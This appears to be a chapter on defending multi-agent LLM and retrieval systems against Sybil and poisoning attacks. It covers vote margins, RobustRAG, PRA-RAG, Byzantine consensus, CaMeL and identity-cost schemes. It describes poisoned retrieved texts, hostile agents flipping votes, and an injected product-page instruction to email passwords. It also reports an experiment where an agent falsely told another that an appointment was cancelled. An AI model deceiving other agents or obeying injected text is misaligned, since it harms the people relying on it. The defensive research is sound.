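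## Limiting what each addition can do

An operator who can't reliably tell false advisers from honest ones can still keep the effect of each addition to the system small. The operator can then calculate how many additions an attacker needs, without judging any of them.

### The margin of a vote

Suppose nine honest advisers vote on a vaccine refrigerator, seven for A and two for C. The manufacturer of C then adds advisers that all vote for C. If it adds four, A still wins 7 to 6. If it adds five, the vote is tied 7 to 7, and if it adds six, C wins 8 to 7.

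In general, let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up among the honest votes, and f the number of added votes. Then

- if f < m, the result stands
- if f = m, the attacker can force a tie
- if f > m, the attacker can overturn the result

The number of votes an injection-only attacker must add depends on the margin, not the size of the group. If 101 honest advisers split 51 to 50, two added votes are enough. A modification attacker needs fewer votes, because switching a vote from A to C changes the margin by two. For example, three switched votes turn 7 to 2 into 4 to 5.

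This arithmetic covers only the added votes, not any honest votes that newcomers change by persuasion.

The purchasing assistant sees only the vote totals and doesn't know which votes are honest. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) prove that if at most f votes are hostile and the observed lead is greater than f, the winner also leads among the honest voters. Hostile votes can account for at most f of the lead, so the rest must come from honest votes. They also prove that a lead of f or less isn't enough to guarantee this result.

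If three hostile votes go to C, for example, the assistant sees 7 votes for A and 5 for C. A still leads, but by less than three, and the same totals could have come from honest votes of 4 for A and 5 for C, plus three hostile votes for A. A careful assistant would have to refer the decision to the clinic manager, so three added votes can block a decision that takes six to reverse.

One case from Xu and Ounis's tests shows how hostile agents can overturn a small lead. Ten agents running on GPT-4o mini, two of them hostile, judged claims about the climate. On one claim, five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support". Both hostile agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at 5 to 5. The protocol's published tie-break rule put "support" first, so that answer won and received a valid certificate with five signatures. Xu and Ounis had designed the protocol themselves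 and found the flaw while auditing it.

They then measured how often the group still reached a decision when the protocol required a larger lead.

| Lead required | Decisions when attackers vote blind | Decisions when attackers read the honest answers first |
|---|---|---|
| None on the main path (original rule) | 90% | 92% |
| 1 | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 72% | 64% |

Only a lead of three gives a guarantee against two hostile agents, and it leaves roughly a third of the 50 claims undecided. A lead of one was enough to remove the only decision that went against the honest agents' most common answer. But zero failures in 50 claims is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so an operator who chooses the smaller lead is relying on a small sample.

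### Answering from each text separately

RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, splits the retrieved texts into groups, by default one text per group. The model answers the question from each group alone or replies that it doesn't know, so one malicious text can spoil only one answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers in something like a vote.

The system still has to combine them. For multiple-choice questions it takes a majority vote, but free answers may express the same thing in different words, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead. It extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count is at least

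μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the surviving keywords, without seeing the texts again. In the tests on short answers, α was 0.2 and β was 3. If all ten texts lead to an answer, a keyword needs a count of two, so a single malicious text can't introduce a keyword that no honest answer contains. If only five texts lead to an answer, the threshold drops to one and the protection disappears.

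Keywords lose too much information in longer answers, so RobustRAG has another method for those. Before each word, the model computes the probability of every possible next word from each text separately, and the system adds up these probabilities. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A text can add at most 1 to any word's total. If the leading word is not far enough ahead, the system uses the word that the model would choose without any texts. With k′ malicious texts, the leading word is safe if

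total(leading word) − total(runner-up) > η + k′

where η is the lead below which the system falls back on the model alone. This is the vote margin again, with fractions of votes.

These limits make it possible to prove a certificate for a question. It states that

quality(answer) ≥ τ for every possible choice of k′ malicious texts

whatever the texts contain and wherever they rank. For factual questions, quality is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and certified accuracy is the share of questions for which τ is 1. Because the proof covers every such choice, a new kind of attack within the same budget cannot invalidate the result. Filters offer no such assurance.

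An attacker can write infinitely many malicious texts, but they can change which keywords survive in only a limited number of ways. Keywords with high enough counts in the honest answers always survive and those with low enough counts never do, so the attacker controls only the ones in between. The certification program tries every combination of these contested keywords, has the model answer from each, and records the worst result. If there are more than 15, it abandons the search and counts the question as uncertified.

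On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, the keyword method with Mistral 7B answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. With one malicious text among ten, its certified accuracy was 38%. An undefended system using the same model answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certified accuracy. On Natural Questions, the keyword method answered 61% correctly without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 26%.

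The certified figure is a lower bound, and real attacks may do much less damage. When Xiang and colleagues added one poisoned text per question on RealtimeQA, the keyword method still answered 72% correctly, compared with 16% for the undefended system. The true worst case lies between the certified 38% and 72%. The researchers used only 100 questions per benchmark. They also counted an answer as correct if it contained the right one, so a certified answer may also contain a wrong one.

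A certificate is also limited to measuring how well a system would hold up on questions like those in the test. The purchasing assistant can't use one to check whether today's recommendation is safe, because computing it requires the correct answer and the retrieved texts as they were before any attack, which the assistant doesn't have.

RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary retrieval. Reading each text separately also prevents the model from connecting facts in different texts. If one text gives a refrigerator's temperature range and another its delivery time, no single text shows that it meets requirements for both. Reading texts in larger groups helps, but then one malicious text spoils the answer of its whole group, and there are fewer groups to outvote it.

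The most important limit on any method that relies only on the retrieved texts is that the useful honest texts must outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, even a careful human reader couldn't tell which were right. When five of the ten retrieved texts were malicious, RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero. Honest texts that don't answer the question don't count toward the majority. Zhang and colleagues found that many questions have only one or two useful texts, so two malicious ones would often be enough to match them.

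### Choosing texts that most others resemble

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the model to write an answer for every text. The method retrieves K texts and forms every possible subset of n texts (56 subsets when K is 8 and n is 3). It represents each subset as a vector and looks for the smallest ball centred on one of these vectors that contains more than half of them. The model then receives a weighted average of the vectors of the texts in the central subset.

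The guarantee requires that subsets without any poisoned text make up more than half of the total. With e poisoned texts among the K, the condition is

C(K − e, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. With eight texts and subsets of three, one poisoned text leaves 35 clean subsets out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20. Retrieving 20 texts raises the tolerance to three poisoned ones, but larger subsets lower it, because each poisoned text then appears in a larger share of them.

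The method bounds how far poisoned texts can move the averaged vector. It does not guarantee a correct answer, since "C keeps vaccines from freezing" and "C does not keep vaccines from freezing" may have similar vectors. To show that the central subset is clean, Tan and colleagues also assume that every subset with a poisoned text lies some distance from the clean ones. An attacker could try to break this assumption by imitating honest texts.

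PRA-RAG did well against the attacks it was tested on. On MS-MARCO with the model Vicuna 7B, attacks that poisoned one of eight texts succeeded 33% of the time against an undefended system and 1% of the time against PRA-RAG. Accuracy under attack was 35% without the defense and 68% with it. When there was no attack, PRA-RAG lowered accuracy from 73% to 63%, so operators who are rarely attacked might lose more than they gain by using it. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with about 26 for RobustRAG.

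The researchers also tested 20 texts with four of them poisoned, one more than the condition allows for subsets of three. The attack still succeeded at most 2% of the time with subsets of that size. The method can evidently work beyond its guarantee, but its protection there depends on whether it handles that kind of attack well.

### Deleting nodes at random

Counting separate answers is harder in a graph, because an added node may influence many others through its links. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore deletes parts of the graph at random before classifying its nodes. Each node loses all its links with probability p, and each link disappears with probability q. The system repeats this 100,000 times in the main tests and gives each node the label it received most often.

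If every link from the attacker's nodes happens to disappear, the attack has no effect on that round. For r added nodes with at most t links each, the probability of this is at least

s = [p + (1 − p)(p + q − pq)^t]^r

In the remaining share of rounds, 1 − s, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every round votes for the runner-up. A label is therefore safe if

s · (lead without an attack) > 1 − s

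where the lead is the difference between the two most frequent labels' shares of the rounds. This is another vote margin, except that the voters are random versions of the graph. The researchers estimate the lead from samples, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence and not with certainty.

If an attacker adds ten nodes with five links each, deleting nodes with probability 0.9 and links with probability 0.8 makes s about 0.91, so a lead of just over ten percentage points is enough. Deleting only links, again with probability 0.8, would remove all 50 of the attacker's links in only about one round in 70,000, so no certificate would be possible.

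On the citation network Cora-ML, the method certified correct labels for 72.9% of papers against this budget. Its accuracy without an attack was 73.5%, compared with 80.9% for a version that deleted only links and certified nothing. The method's certified accuracy is close to its accuracy without an attack, probably because heavy deletion leaves the model little to learn from neighbours. At the deletion rates in the example, a paper that keeps its own links at all retains only one in 50 of them, so the model nearly ignores links.

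The guarantee is much weaker where neighbours matter more. Lai and colleagues also certified a film recommender with 943 users, which can't recommend anything without data on what people watched. Without an attack, 20.9% of its recommendations matched films the user had in fact rated. Against ten fake users with ten ratings each, the method could guarantee only 1.8%. A marketplace that ranks suppliers by customer ratings is closer to this recommender than to a citation network.

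### Agreement and trimming

A group of agents without a trusted vote counter has to agree on the result by exchanging messages. The classical limit mentioned earlier, that fewer than a third of a fixed membership may be Byzantine, can be written as

n ≥ 3f + 1

where n is the number of participants and f the number of Byzantine ones. The reason is that f participants may never reply, so the others must be able to decide after n − f replies. Any two sets of n − f participants share at least n − 2f members. If all of those could be Byzantine, they could give each set a different story and lead honest participants to different decisions. At least one shared member must be honest, so n − 2f has to be greater than f.

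Xu and Ounis state that this bound applies to protocols that reach exact agreement without relying on chance, in networks where messages may be delayed for an unknown time. Some forms of agreement tolerate more Byzantine participants if messages arrive within a known time and everyone can sign them. In either case, the honest participants must follow the protocol.

Agreement means that the honest participants all accept the same result, which may still be the one the attacker wants. Nine honest advisers can tolerate four Byzantine ones, since the total of 13 meets the required minimum of 3 × 4 + 1. But if the honest advisers split 5 to 4, the four Byzantine advisers can side with the minority and win the vote 8 to 5, and the protocol will ensure that every honest adviser accepts that result.

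Some methods limit what each message can do while the discussion is still going. Suppose five advisers estimate a delivery time at 9, 10, 11, 12 and 90 days, and at most one of them is malicious. An agent that discards the highest and lowest values averages 10, 11 and 12. More generally, if at most F values are malicious, discarding the F highest and F lowest leaves only values within the range of the honest ones.

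Text answers can't be sorted from highest to lowest as numbers can, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by score instead. In its method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent writes an answer and uses its own model to score that answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then revises its answer after reading the rest. The agents ignore what others say about themselves, so an attacker can't gain anything by reporting high confidence.

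The method also needs a network in which no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. The network must be well connected too, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. This keeps the agents from splitting into isolated camps when each discards F messages.

In one test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol discussed competition mathematics with three hostile ones. With the method, the honest majority was correct on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for an earlier method that trusted each agent's stated confidence. But each honest agent had solved every problem before the discussion began, so they would have done slightly better without it.

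The tests covered only networks of seven and nine agents, and every attacker repeated a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. The trained attacker in the debates by Ju and colleagues would be harder to defend against. The method also depends on how well the agents can judge an answer. A model can check a calculation fairly well, but it may have no way to check whether refrigerator C's door seal lasts.

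### Free text and shared mistakes

Vote counting works for advisers that choose from a list, but it does not protect the reasons they give. Xu and Ounis tested attackers that voted with the honest majority and supported its choice with false reasoning. The protocol compared vector representations of the agents' explanations and tried to certify only a group of similar ones. In a pilot with ten claims, the certified result included poisoned reasoning every time.

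The honest agents' explanations differed more from each other than from the attackers' explanations. One honest explanation in ten lay at least 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while typical attacks lay between 0.58 and 0.85. A threshold wide enough to keep 90% of the honest explanations would therefore admit most attacks. In another small pilot, a stricter output format reduced the spread of the honest answers by a factor of about twenty, and they then differed more from the attacks than from each other. The purchasing assistant could likewise ask its advisers for a model number, a price and a temperature range instead of an essay, although it would lose any warning that didn't fit the format.

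A more basic problem is that honest agents may make the same mistake. All the bounds above depend on the number of hostile participants and treat the others as separate sources of evidence. If the advisers run on the same model, they may all misread the same data sheet. In 14 of the 50 climate tasks, the most common honest answer differed from the benchmark's label. Not all 14 answers were mistakes, because some of the labels were stronger than the evidence supported. But a certificate would have looked the same whether the honest answer was right or wrong.

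Shared sources also let a single addition move several votes. Suppose four of the seven advisers that prefer A retrieve the same poisoned document and switch to C. The vote goes from 7 to 2 for A to 6 to 3 for C, although the attacker hasn't added a single adviser. If one document can switch up to c votes, then d documents can reduce the margin by 2cd, and the result is certain to survive only if

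m > 2cd

An operator can lower c by giving advisers different models and different sources. Counting advisers without checking what they have in common overstates the protection.

### Limiting the consequences

An operator can also limit what happens after an agent has believed something false, for example by separating untrusted text from the power to act. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues did this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model reads outside text and extracts the values the program needs, but can't call any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and blocks an action if the operator's rules don't allow it to use values from that source.

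The purchasing assistant's program might search for refrigerators, compare their prices and temperature ranges, and order one for delivery to the clinic. Instructions on a product page to email the clinic's passwords to a stranger would have no effect, because the program contains no such step.

Such limits make some tasks impossible or more awkward, especially those in which the next step depends on what a text says. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seems a small loss for an assistant that can spend money. But the guarantee covers the assistant's actions, not the accuracy of the facts it uses. The program is meant to accept values such as a temperature range, so a false one may still lead the assistant to buy the wrong refrigerator, even if the delivery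 address is correct and the price is within budget.

Spending limits work even if the assistant believes everything it reads, but their effect depends on whether they apply to each supplier or to total spending. If the clinic allows €3,000 per supplier, a manufacturer with ten supplier accounts can take €30,000. If it allows the assistant €3,000 a month in total, it can lose no more than that each month, however many suppliers join. However, honest suppliers share the same limit, so a bad purchase may use up the money for a good one.

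### The number that every proof assumes

Unlike most limits, a cap on total spending holds however many additions an attacker makes, but it doesn't help the clinic choose a refrigerator. The guarantees about answers all assume a limit that someone else has to enforce. Voting needs a limit on the number of hostile voters, RobustRAG and PRA-RAG need one on the number of malicious texts among those retrieved, and the guarantees for graphs need one on the number of added nodes and their links. Self-Anchored Consensus needs a limit on each agent's hostile neighbours.

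Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results from a trusted search engine. Tan and colleagues argue that heavy poisoning would be prohibitively expensive. Both arguments may hold for popular subjects on the open web, but they are less convincing for a new refrigerator that only its manufacturer has described.

The assumption is still needed if the clinics recruit more honest advisers. With 90 advisers instead of nine, and the same proportions in favour of A and C, the margin would rise from 5 to 50, and the manufacturer would need 51 added votes instead of six. That is a real obstacle if each adviser requires a separate company or a deposit, but hardly one if a script can register them all in a minute.

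## Making identities costly

If six false advisers can overturn the clinics' vote, the clinics could make advisers expensive to register. The guarantees for votes and retrieved texts depend on a limit on additions, which a high enough price would impose. This works only if the attacker has to pay the full price for every identity and honest advisers can afford it.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

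*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how a computer on a network can tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. Its model favours the defender. Every message reaches everyone within a known time, participants can sign what they send, and attackers can't block anyone. A participant can learn about unfamiliar identities from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from others who vouch for them.

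Without an authority, two strangers can show that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest participant that the system wants to admit. If an attacker has ρ times that participant's resources, it can present at least

g = ⌊ρ⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. A puzzle that a small clinic's only server can solve in time would let the owner of 1,000 such servers pass as 1,000 advisers.

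This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same machines to solve one puzzle after another indefinitely. Tests of storage space are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data. However, these tests would fill most of an honest participant's disk.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the system accepts anyone vouched for by five accepted identities, a single attacker with the resources of six minimal participants can present five identities, then use them to vouch for as many others as it likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants, it can present a different identity to each group of five and end up with 20.

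Douceur concludes that in a system without an authority, participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required for an identity must exceed the number of faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. They seem no more realistic for agents, which may run on anything from a laptop to a data centre and can join at any time.

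The result allows for an authority, and many systems rely on one without calling it that. Douceur's examples include systems that identify computers by network address and so rely on whoever assigns the addresses. The official catalogue of MCP servers relies on GitHub and domain registrars in the same way. If a supplier can open ten GitHub accounts, the catalogue's check of account ownership can't show that they all belong to that supplier. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate.

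### What this means for counting

A rule that counts participants in fact counts identities. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give the number that an attacker needs for a share τ of the total when there are N honest identities:

g = ⌈τN / (1 − τ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. An attacker facing nine honest advisers needs five identities to make up a third of the total and nine to make up half. Rules that count identities can therefore tolerate far fewer dishonest parties than they seem to. If a system can withstand faults in a third of its identities, and each attacker can present ten, it can withstand faults in only a thirtieth of the parties.

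Provably separate advisers may still share a model or a data sheet. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that comparing their reports cannot always reveal this, because independent observations can produce identical reports, and a single observation can be reworked into very different ones.

### Votes that nobody gains by repeating

Instead of keeping out extra identities, a system could use a voting rule that makes them useless. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out exactly which rules have this property, also treat all options alike and never reward a voter for staying away. They all have the following form:

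1. With some fixed probability, ignore the votes and pick an option at random.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, it wins.
3. If the voters disagree about the two, toss a fair coin.

With only refrigerators A and C as options, the best such rule picks the unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise tosses a coin. The clinics' vote of 7 to 2 would end in a coin toss, as would a vote of 100 to 1. With four refrigerators, the rule first draws two, so even a refrigerator that every adviser ranks first wins only half the time. The rule removes the reward for extra votes by ignoring almost all the information in the honest ones.

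A small cost per extra vote improves matters a great deal. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), assume that each voter casts one vote for free and pays c for each additional one, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to that voter. If A has a votes and C has b, with a at least as large as b and b above zero, the best rule with two options is

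P(A wins) = min{1, ½ + c · (a − b)}

An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, the cost of an identity divided by the gain from winning, so it is never worth more than it costs. If the sale of refrigerator C would earn its manufacturer €1,000 and an additional identity costs €100, c is 0.1 and A is certain to win a 7 to 2 vote. At €10 per identity, A's chance falls to 55%, and at 15 cents it is 50.1%, which is almost a coin toss.

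The price of an identity therefore has to grow with the profit an attacker could make. If 50 clinics follow the same recommendation, the manufacturer's profit is 50 times as large, so an identity has to cost 50 times as much to give the same protection. The clinics would also have to guess that profit, and a manufacturer that wants to win a new market may value a sale at far more than the profit from it.

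In large groups, this rule almost always selects the option that a majority vote without false names would select, because close results become rare. But the rule assumes that each voter pays for its own extra votes. If voters who want the same result can share the cost, as a manufacturer and its dealers easily could, they can manipulate the rule, and the best rule that prevents this is much weaker. With c at 0.1 and each option the favourite of between one third and two thirds of voters, that second rule selects the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large groups.

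### False names in auctions

Extra identities can also help a bidder in an auction, even though each one has to pay for what it wins. The problem arises in combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on several goods at once and may want them only as a set. The standard design gives the goods to the combination of bids with the highest total value. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

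payment = best total for the others without this bidder − total for the others with it

If nobody uses false names, bidders do best by stating their true values. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example with two goods, X and Y. Bob values the pair at $100 and Alice values it at $80, and neither wants one good without the other. If both bid honestly, Bob gets the pair and pays $80.

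Now Alice bids under two names, offering $80 for X under one and $80 for Y under the other. Together the bids total $160 and beat Bob's $100. Without the first bidding name, the best total for the others would be Bob's $100. With it, the others get $80, the value of the second name's bid. The first name therefore pays the $20 difference, and by the same calculation so does the second. Alice gets both goods for $40, Bob gets nothing although he values them more, and the seller receives half as much as before.

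*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proves that no combinatorial auction can both make false names useless and always give the goods to those who value them most. The standard design is safe against false names in some cases, such as when the seller offers several units of one product and each further unit is worth no more to a buyer than the last. Selling everything as a single package to the highest bidder, at the price of the second-highest bid, also makes false names useless, but then two buyers who each want one of the goods can't both get what they want.

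False names are somewhat less of a problem in auctions than in votes, because having to pay already discourages some uses of them. The remaining weakness matters most for goods that are used together, such as a refrigerator and an alarm that fits it.

### Who pays for each kind of barrier

The easiest way to make identities harder to create without an authority is to require computation. Douceur describes a puzzle that takes a computer many attempts to solve but anyone can check in one step. Honest newcomers and attackers get the same puzzle, which takes a larger share of resources from participants with less computing power. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier conclusion that such puzzles would not stop spam, because spammers could use large numbers of hijacked computers, and a puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden legitimate senders. One improvement in newer designs is that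 honest participants do much less work than the attacker during a serious attack.

Puzzles are poor proof that agents are independent, because they measure hardware, and one owner can run any number of agents on the same hardware. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) notes that an attacker can repost tests of human effort, such as reading distorted letters, on its own website for visitors to solve. A test that only people can pass would also shut out every honest agent whose owner is not available to take it.

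A registration fee is simple, and software can't copy money. If the clinics charged €100 per adviser, the six identities needed to overturn their vote would cost €600. That would stop an attacker who expects to earn €500, but not one who expects to earn €1,000 or who treats the fee as an advertising expense. Honest advisers would pay too, and a hospital engineer who only wants to report a fault might not bother to register.

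A deposit is cheaper for honest participants because they get it back. Suppose each adviser deposits D, tying up money costs a share r of it, and a dishonest adviser loses the deposit with probability p. The expected cost of an identity is then

- D · r for an honest adviser who never loses the deposit
- D · (r + p) for a dishonest one

If each adviser must post a €500 deposit, tying up that money costs 5% a year, or €25. A dishonest adviser with a 10% chance of losing the deposit expects to pay €75 in total. An attacker with six false advisers would need €3,000 up front but would pay only €450 on average. The attacker's cost depends heavily on whether anyone can prove the wrongdoing. A bidder who wins an auction under a false name and never pays has clearly broken the rules, but an adviser who recommends refrigerator C can always say that it gave an honest opinion.

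*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists deposits among the possible foundations for agent identities, alongside statements by operators and technical fingerprints of the model. It treats the design of an identity system as an open problem. Fingerprints seem the least promising, because two unrelated clinics may well run the same model.

A system can also weight each vote by the voter's deposit. Splitting one deposit among ten identities then adds no influence, so Sybil identities are no longer useful. But the manufacturer may have more money than the clinics' advisers and could outvote them under its own name.

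### When one credential serves several identities

Many websites require something scarce, such as a phone number, for each account. Maleki and colleagues show why this often costs an attacker less than it seems to. Suppose a credential costs K and can support m identities, and each identity costs a further c that cannot be shared. (This c is an amount of money and not a fraction, as it was in the voting rule.) For g identities,

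- separate credentials cost g · (K + c)
- shared credentials cost K · ⌈g/m⌉ + g · c

Their main example uses prices from a study of Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A verification code for one account cost $0.14, and a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42. They assume that each card can verify five accounts. Other costs came to about half a cent per account. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with separate codes, or between $2.02 and $5.38 with shared SIM cards.

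At those prices, the six accounts needed to overturn the clinics' vote would cost about 31 to 59 cents. Even the 51 needed against 90 honest advisers would cost less than $5. Current prices may be quite different, but they would have to be hundreds of times higher to matter to someone selling refrigerators that cost thousands of euros.

Raising the price of an account can even hurt honest people. The table shows how several changes would affect an attacker with 60 accounts and an honest person with one, when SIM cards cost $0.42 each.

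| Change | Added cost for the attacker | Added cost for the honest person |
|---|---|---|
| Each account costs $0.01 more | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| Each verification code costs $0.01 more | None | $0.01 |
| Each SIM card costs $0.01 more | $0.12 | None |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

More expensive codes burden only the honest person, because the attacker uses SIM cards. The limit of three accounts helps most, because sharing a card then saves nothing. But it also restricts users with a good reason to run several accounts, such as a clinic with separate agents for purchasing, appointments and billing. Operators sometimes loosen such limits for other reasons. In 2023, the anonymity network Tor raised the number of servers allowed per network address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues estimate that this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to control a quarter of the servers that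 list Tor's hidden sites, depending on the relative prices of addresses and servers.

The same reasoning applies to agents, whose credentials cost almost nothing. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat a single attacker who runs many agents, each with a valid identity. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a shared knowledge base in which new identities start with very little influence, but acknowledges that an attacker could automatically create thousands of agents and outweigh established contributors. It therefore recommends charging operators for registration and limiting how fast they can create identities, a limit that Moltbook lacked. A charge per operator is harder to spread across agents, as long as somebody checks who the operator is.

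Checking every operator takes work, but a vote may not require it. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method that checks the identities of only some voters on the winning side, one more than the number of votes on the losing side. For the clinics' honest vote of 7 to 2, that means three checks. If the manufacturer adds six votes and C leads 8 to 7, all eight of C's voters have to be checked. The manufacturer can pass the check with only one of its six identities, so the method removes the other five and starts again. A now leads 7 to 3 and wins after four more checks. The method needs a form of identification that each party has only once. Company registration might not qualify, because a manufacturer with several subsidiaries might have several registrations.

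### Trust between people as a scarce resource

An attacker also can't easily copy trust. SybilGuard uses a graph in which each node is an identity. Each link joins two people who know each other well, such as colleagues or relatives, and trust each other not to run false identities. An attacker can create any number of Sybil nodes and link them to each other, but needs an honest person's trust to link one to that person. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues call a link between a Sybil node and an honest node an attack edge.

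If attack edges are scarce, a walk that starts at an honest person and follows links at random will seldom enter the attacker's part of the graph. With g attack edges, n honest people and a walk of w steps from a random honest starting point,

P(the walk crosses an attack edge) ≤ g · w / n

With a million honest people, 100 attack edges and 2,000 steps, this is at most 20%.

SybilGuard makes the walks follow fixed routes. At each node, the link by which a walk enters determines the link by which it leaves, so two routes that pass along the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. An honest participant accepts a stranger only if their routes meet. The routes of two honest participants meet with high probability if they are about √n · log n steps long, for much the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday.

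A Sybil node's route can reach the honest part of the graph only along an attack edge. All routes that enter along one such edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left, so there are at most w of them. Each can register one identity, which gives

accepted Sybil identities ≤ g · w

however many the attacker creates. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit* (2008), improved this by using many short walks in place of one long one. The number accepted per attack edge then grows only with log n.

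The table shows how the two bounds scale. The middle row comes from experiments on an artificial network of a million people. The other rows are extrapolated from it, assuming the constants in the formulas stay the same.

| Honest people | SybilGuard, accepted per attack edge | SybilLimit, accepted per attack edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 130 | about 7 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,000 | about 10 |
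| 100,000,000 | about 27,000 | about 13 |

In the network of a million, an attacker would need about 500 attack edges to outnumber the honest people under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit. SybilGuard's guarantee fails completely above about 15,000 attack edges. Little further improvement is possible, because Yu and colleagues prove that any method of this type must accept at least a constant number of Sybil identities per attack edge.

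SybilRank helps companies that run social networks find fake accounts. It starts short walks through the network from accounts known to be honest and ranks all accounts by the trust that reaches them, so that staff can inspect the lowest-ranked ones. *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts the method ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts staff inspected after user reports.

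### Do real networks fit the assumptions?

These methods assume that honest people are so well connected that a random walk's position soon depends very little on where it began. SybilLimit acknowledges that this assumption was controversial, since people form groups with many internal links and few external ones. It reports tests on three real networks of up to nearly a million nodes, from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, in which walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough.

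Groups remain a problem even if most walks spread quickly. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* notes that all such systems rely on network structure, although their algorithms vary greatly. Structure alone can't distinguish an honest group with few outside links from a group of Sybil nodes. If ten rural clinics are closely linked but only one of them has a link to the city, a walk from a city clinic will rarely reach them, and the defence may reject all ten. An attacker can also choose where to link. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edge of a network, where honest people also have few links, defeat methods that look for bottlenecks.

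Attack edges have also turned out to be less scarce than the methods require. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014; findings first published in 2011) studied confirmed fake accounts on Renren, a large Chinese social network. The fake accounts befriended ordinary users instead of forming tightly linked groups, so they were not separated from real users by the small number of links that random-walk methods rely on. *Social Turing Tests*, which used data from Renren and Facebook, also describes realistic fake accounts that befriend legitimate users.

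This evidence counts against using online friendships as proof of trust, but it doesn't refute the theorems. SybilGuard had required strong ties and warned that these were quite different from friendships in a chat room. But large networks record friendships far more often than trust. SybilRank's results at Tuenti show that online friendships can still help find fakes, though the 90% figure doesn't measure how many fakes ranked too high for anyone to inspect.

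Later methods dropped the assumption that attack edges are scarce. *Íntegro* argues that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social engineering. It predicts which users are likely to accept fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in another trial at Tuenti, this method was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. A tenfold improvement on the 90% precision SybilRank had in the other trial is impossible, so the two trials must have differed in the accounts they examined or in how they measured precision. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method used on Facebook's network that considers how people respond to a new account's friend requests. Its ranking quality was above 0.9 for accounts that had sent only a few requests. Because these methods also rely on behaviour, they may share other detectors' weakness against attackers who adapt.

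### Do agents have such a graph?

Agents leave a record of which other agents they call, and this record forms a graph. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a marketplace in which five to ten Sybil agents mostly called each other. A ranking based only on use gave these agents more weight than any of the three other rankings tested did, although the agents were slower and riskier than average. Including measured competence in the ranking reduced their weight considerably. Sybil agents can easily call each other, so these calls can't serve as evidence of trust.

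Calls from honest agents would be better evidence, but agents may grant trust too easily. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents with different principals arrange meetings. One agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, the deception worked in every run, and some agents changed their calendars even after noting that nobody had verified the claim. It worked less often when one agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If agents could create trust links themselves, an attacker might get attack edges just by asking.

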